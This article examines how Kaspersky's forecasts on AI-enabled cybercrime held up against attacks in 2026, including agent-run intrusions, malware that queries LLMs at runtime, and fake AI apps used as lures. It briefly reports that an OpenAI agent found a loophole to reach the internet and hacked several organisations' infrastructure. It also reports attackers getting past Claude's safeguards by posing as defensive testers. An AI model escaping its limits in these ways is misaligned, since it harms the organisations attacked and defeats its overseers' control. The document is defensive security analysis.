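These figures are probably too low, because the FBI counts a case as AI-related only when the victim mentions AI, and someone fooled by a good fake may never find out. Some ordinary tricks could also be counted as AI fraud if victims wrongly blame AI. In a 2023 extortion attempt in Arizona, a mother was certain she had heard her daughter's voice on the phone, but Kaspersky cautioned that a person could have imitated the girl without AI.

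Neither total separates live fakes from prepared ones, so the losses can't show whether live deepfakes are still mainly for advanced users. Kaspersky's later texts don't settle the question either. *How to recognize a deepfake* (February 2026) describes the technology for fake video and voice messages as "accessible to anyone", but such messages are prepared fakes. None of the seven trends in Kaspersky's forecast for 2027, as Gibson reported them, is about deepfakes.

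## Malware writing and automated attacks

Kaspersky's assessment changed more on hacking than on fraud. In 2023, Tushkanov and his three co-authors thought LLMs gave hackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. By the end of 2026, the company expected attacks run by AI agents to become commonplace.

### The 2023 assessment

Kaspersky's 2023 report rates LLMs below a search engine as a source of hacking advice, but more favorably as programming aids. It accepts that people who write malware (malicious software) can work faster with an LLM, and adds that "the same applies to modern IDEs and CI tools". Developers use an IDE to write and debug code, and CI tools automatically build and test the code after each change. Both make programmers, including criminals, more productive, but neither has transformed cybercrime.

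The comparison between an LLM and an IDE works for a criminal who can already program. But an IDE is almost useless to someone who can't, whereas an LLM will write code from a plain-language description. The comparison therefore covers gains in speed but leaves out the help LLMs give beginners, which Tushkanov emphasised two years later.

The same report more accurately predicted AI assistants for penetration testers, the specialists whom companies hire to attack their systems and find weaknesses. Such an assistant would read the results of earlier commands, suggest the next one and run it if the user approved. It might also partly automate the spread from one machine to others on the network. The report called the tool "just a fantasy at this point", although it also said that similar products already existed. It raised concerns about malicious use and suggested that preventing it might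 require regulation or restricted access. In 2026, attackers used free software that closely matches the report's description.

### The argument that defenders gain as much

The authors argued that defenders would get the same automation as attackers. If AI can attack a network, the network's owner can run the attack first and fix the weaknesses it finds. If an LLM speeds up writing malware, it also speeds up writing software that detects malware. They concluded that new opportunities could "easily" offset the risks, and Tushkanov was still making a version of this argument in 2025.

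It assumes that both sides can get the same tools and adopt them equally fast, and that attack and defence cost about the same.

Equal access is the safest of these assumptions. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and defenders can also use the strongest closed models openly, while criminals must disguise their purpose or risk losing their accounts. Defenders also have the source code of their own software, and installing a fix for a flaw stops every attacker who relied on it. AI helps defenders find these flaws. According to the Russian site SecurityLab (2026), the number of published software vulnerabilities reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, which experts attribute mainly to automated code analysis.

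Defenders are less likely to adopt new tools as quickly as attackers. An attacker can install a free tool in an evening and loses little if it malfunctions. A school has to find the money, check that the tool won't leak data or interrupt lessons, and get somebody to act on the results. A published flaw is as useful to attackers as to defenders until somebody installs the fix.

The effort required of each side can also be very unequal, as the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, found. They used to pay outsiders who reported security flaws, and had confirmed 87 flaws and paid more than $100,000 by the end of January 2026, when they stopped the payments because of low-quality reports, many of them written with AI. According to SecurityLab, the share of valid reports fell from more than 15% before the spread of generative AI to less than 5% in 2025.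 A fall from 15% to 5% means checking twenty reports to find one real flaw, instead of about seven.

The people who sent these reports mostly wanted the reward, so this was not an attack. But the reports show that AI can make something much easier to produce without making it much easier to check. Kaspersky expects a similar problem inside companies in 2027, when employees will generate code in minutes that takes days to review, as Gibson reported.

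The argument is also about defenders as a group. Even if their total gains matched those of attackers, a bank with a large security team could gain more than its attackers while a school with one technician gained less.

### The two forecasts of 2026

In January 2026, Kaspersky predicted that attackers would use AI across most stages of the kill chain. Attackers were already using LLMs to write code, build infrastructure and automate routine tasks, and the company expected them to add other stages, including communication, the search for vulnerabilities and the deployment of tools. The 2023 discussion covered separate uses, such as writing an email or a piece of code. An AI that can handle several stages in a row can work as an agent, using the results of one stage in the next without a person in between.

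Kaspersky also expected attackers to hide signs that they had used AI. This may well be right, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because finding few visible cases would also be consistent with it.

The other important prediction was that open-weight models would approach the best closed ones in many cybersecurity tasks while circulating without comparable restrictions. Users can remove the refusals a developer has trained into an open-weight model, and the developer can't see what they do with it on their own hardware.

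In its forecast for 2027, which CNews carried on 30 November 2026, Kaspersky expects attacks through AI agents to become commonplace and attackers to need less skill. It expects people to set the objectives and supervise the model instead of carrying out each task themselves. It also expects providers' safeguards to have "little effect on attackers", because open models can already support attacks and often run on consumer hardware.

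These predictions are Kaspersky's. Tushkanov himself said that exact predictions even a year ahead had become "nearly impossible", since "what used to take years now happens in weeks". He recommended a comprehensive approach to AI security and Kaspersky's products. He didn't comment on the skill threshold or say whether defenders still gain as much as attackers, and none of the seven trends in the forecast includes the claim that they do.

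The prediction about safeguards seems too strong. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the AI company Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had disrupted a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign against about 30 targets, in which its model Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests, but Anthropic could still see the activity and stop it. Attackers who switch to an open model on their own machines avoid this risk. They may have to accept a weaker model, though that may be enough against a poorly defended network.

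### What attackers did with agents in 2026

On 2 November 2026, Kaspersky published what it billed as the first detailed technical analysis of a real attack automated with AI, CNews reported. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration testing framework, against educational institutions in several African and Latin American countries. Anthropic's case was a year older, so Kaspersky's claim to be first depends on the technical detail.

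*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the attackers divided the work between themselves and an LLM. They broke in by hand through a compromised database server, spent about a day exploring, and then did nothing for two weeks. After that they installed a small program on the victim's network. It contained no AI and only carried out commands from the attackers' server, where an LLM planned each step.

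The agent secured its access and examined the first machine within two minutes. It then mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later, it spread to other machines, stole passwords and exported a database in less than an hour. Three to four days after the attackers deployed the agent, they had the administrator accounts that control the whole network.

In this account, the agent was active for a total of only about six hours. For the rest of those days it was apparently waiting, perhaps for instructions, so the attack could have gone much faster. It is harder to say how much time the AI saved, because nobody carried out the same attack by hand.

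The case supports Kaspersky's prediction about the human role, since people chose the targets and set the goals while the model chose the commands. It is weaker evidence that AI lowers the skill needed for an attack, because these attackers could break into a server without it. Kaspersky did not link them to a known group, though several clues suggested they spoke Chinese.

Other attackers have used the same framework. Microsoft linked CyberStrikeAI to an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attackers accessed subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). A defender relying on a person to read each alert would probably have been too late. In *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, the security company Team Cymru expected strong adoption among Chinese-speaking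 attackers and thought state-sponsored groups were likely to use the tool as well.

The largest campaign Zorz describes used a different framework, ARTEX. The security company CrowdStrike found that an espionage group linked to China had used it to attack more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside the networks of nine of them, though there may have been others. When one approach failed, the agents tried another, but their techniques were familiar. The operator stepped in at decision points, and in one case supplied login keys from data stolen years earlier.

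ARTEX ran mostly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an agent that also ran mostly on DeepSeek models. Suspected Kazakhstan-linked hackers used it to spy on Central Asian governments, and an operator could direct it from a phone. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but also sells access through its own servers, so the choice of model doesn't show whether a provider could control the attackers' use of it.

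Consumer hardware probably won't be enough for every attack. In one intrusion, the ARTEX planning agents took in roughly 1.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Even if that intrusion lasted the full 11 days, they averaged about 1,500 tokens a second. Much of this was probably the same text fed in repeatedly, which takes less computing to process, but it would still be a heavy load for a home computer.

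### Malware that calls a model while it runs

In another design, the malware itself queries an LLM for new code or commands after it reaches the victim's computer. In theory, this helps it evade detection, because the code can differ on every machine.

In January 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were using its Gemini models to work faster but had not developed new capabilities with them. In November 2025, the group described the first malware it had seen that called an LLM while running. One program, PROMPTFLUX, used Gemini to rewrite its own code and was still experimental. Another, PROMPTSTEAL, got its commands from an open-weight model, and Russian military hackers had used it against Ukraine.

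Ciancaglini and Sancho of Trend Micro doubted, with good reason, that criminals would get much from malware that generates its own code. The malware has to contact a model, and defenders can notice or block that connection. If it uses a provider's service, the provider can cancel the account and disable every copy. The model may also make a mistake that nobody is there to correct. A criminal who wants many versions of a program can instead generate and test them beforehand.

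CyberStrikeAI avoids most of these problems by keeping the model on the attackers' server. The doubts about self-writing malware are therefore only weak evidence against Kaspersky's forecast about agents.

### The same threats on a larger scale, or new attackers?

The attacks of 2026 mostly used known methods. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes research released around the Black Hat security conference in August, which found that AI increased the speed and scale of attacks but did not replace existing techniques. Five days earlier, THE Journal's *Check Point Researchers* (2026) had reported the security company Check Point's view that AI was now operating within live attacks and making sophisticated capabilities more accessible. The two findings are compatible because AI can make existing techniques available to more people.

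There is less evidence about who can carry out attacks. Most of the detailed cases involve espionage groups, which had skilled staff before they used AI agents. The clearest criminal case is an attack on European schools with 3AM, a type of ransomware (malware that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment). Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, describes it as the first of its kind that the security company Bitdefender had investigated, with a person carrying out some parts and an AI agent apparently running others. Ofonagoro (2026), in *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack*, reports that the attackers compromised three networks and encrypted 37 machines at a British school, but more cautiously describes "signs of possible AI use". Here too, a person could carry out part of the attack without AI.

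Security companies may be overlooking beginners, since a clumsy attack on a small shop is unlikely to get a long technical report. In 2023, Kaspersky's dark web team found people discussing and experimenting with AI. By December 2026, it was reporting that AI tools had begun to sell actively on the dark web that year, according to CNews. These sales are some indirect evidence of demand from less skilled people, since a criminal who can build such a tool has less reason to buy one. But they don't show that the tools work, or that the buyers went on to attack anyone successfully.

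An accident mentioned in Kaspersky's forecast for 2027 is better evidence that an attack doesn't need a skilled attacker. An OpenAI agent found a loophole to reach the internet and hacked into the infrastructure of several organisations, with no criminal directing it. But OpenAI is a leading AI company, and criminals may not have had an agent as capable.

The Russian security company BI.ZONE put the share of AI-assisted attacks on Russian companies at less than 1% in 2025, in *Forbidden Hyena hacktivists use AI‑generated scripts against Russian companies* (2026). The true share may be higher, because investigators can count only the attacks in which they recognise AI. The figure also predates the agent campaigns of late 2026. Still, AI-assisted attacks would have to increase greatly to be "commonplace" in 2027.

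On this evidence, AI clearly lets competent attackers do more. Kaspersky's claim that it also lets unskilled people carry out attacks is plausible, especially given how well LLMs now write code, but the published attacks don't yet show this.

### AI as bait

The largest number in Kaspersky's forecast for 2027 is 92,000 attacks by malware disguised as AI services. It counts attacks that used AI as bait, not attacks carried out with AI. Readers could easily confuse the two because the number appears in a text about AI-driven threats, directly after the words "the threat is already tangible".

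Victims typically look for a chatbot, download a file that appears to be one, and install malware. According to Kaspersky, the files included ordinary malware such as spyware and banking trojans, which steal financial details. In one campaign, the hacking group Silver Fox distributed fake Claude applications for Windows, macOS and Linux.

Criminals imitate AI products in line with their popularity. In attacks on small and medium-sized businesses at the beginning of 2026, Kaspersky found that 42% of the lures imitated ChatGPT, 24% Claude and 20% DeepSeek. The number of such attacks had grown almost fivefold in a year. The increase could have happened just because more people were looking for AI tools and criminals switched from other popular names. The count would also exclude the CyberStrikeAI attacks, because those attackers used AI without pretending to offer it.

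### Eugene Kaspersky's forecast

Eugene Kaspersky, the company's founder and chief executive, admitted more directly than Tushkanov that he had misjudged the pace. He wrote a column on AI agents for the Russian magazine Expert in November 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *卡巴斯基CEO警告：AI短期内未必毁灭人类，但正成为黑客新武器* (2026) ("Kaspersky's CEO warns that AI may not destroy humanity soon but is becoming hackers' new weapon"), reported that he had expected a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in five years, but that the capabilities had appeared in less than two.

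He also explained what had changed his mind. He used to think that language models could do no serious harm as long as nobody connected them to a "red button", but he now believes that an agent with enough permissions might press it. His explanation fits the technical change between 2023 and 2026 better than a general statement about fast progress does. The 2023 authors were mostly judging models that gave advice, which a person then had to understand and carry out. An agent carries out the commands itself, and if it can see that a command failed and try another, bad advice is less of an obstacle.

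Eugene Kaspersky said that agents were already helping criminals develop more sophisticated and targeted malware, and that attacks were becoming cheaper and easier. He and his company share a commercial interest in that warning. But he admitted that a particular forecast was wrong and said by how much, whereas Tushkanov called forecasting in general "nearly impossible" without saying which of the earlier judgements he would withdraw.
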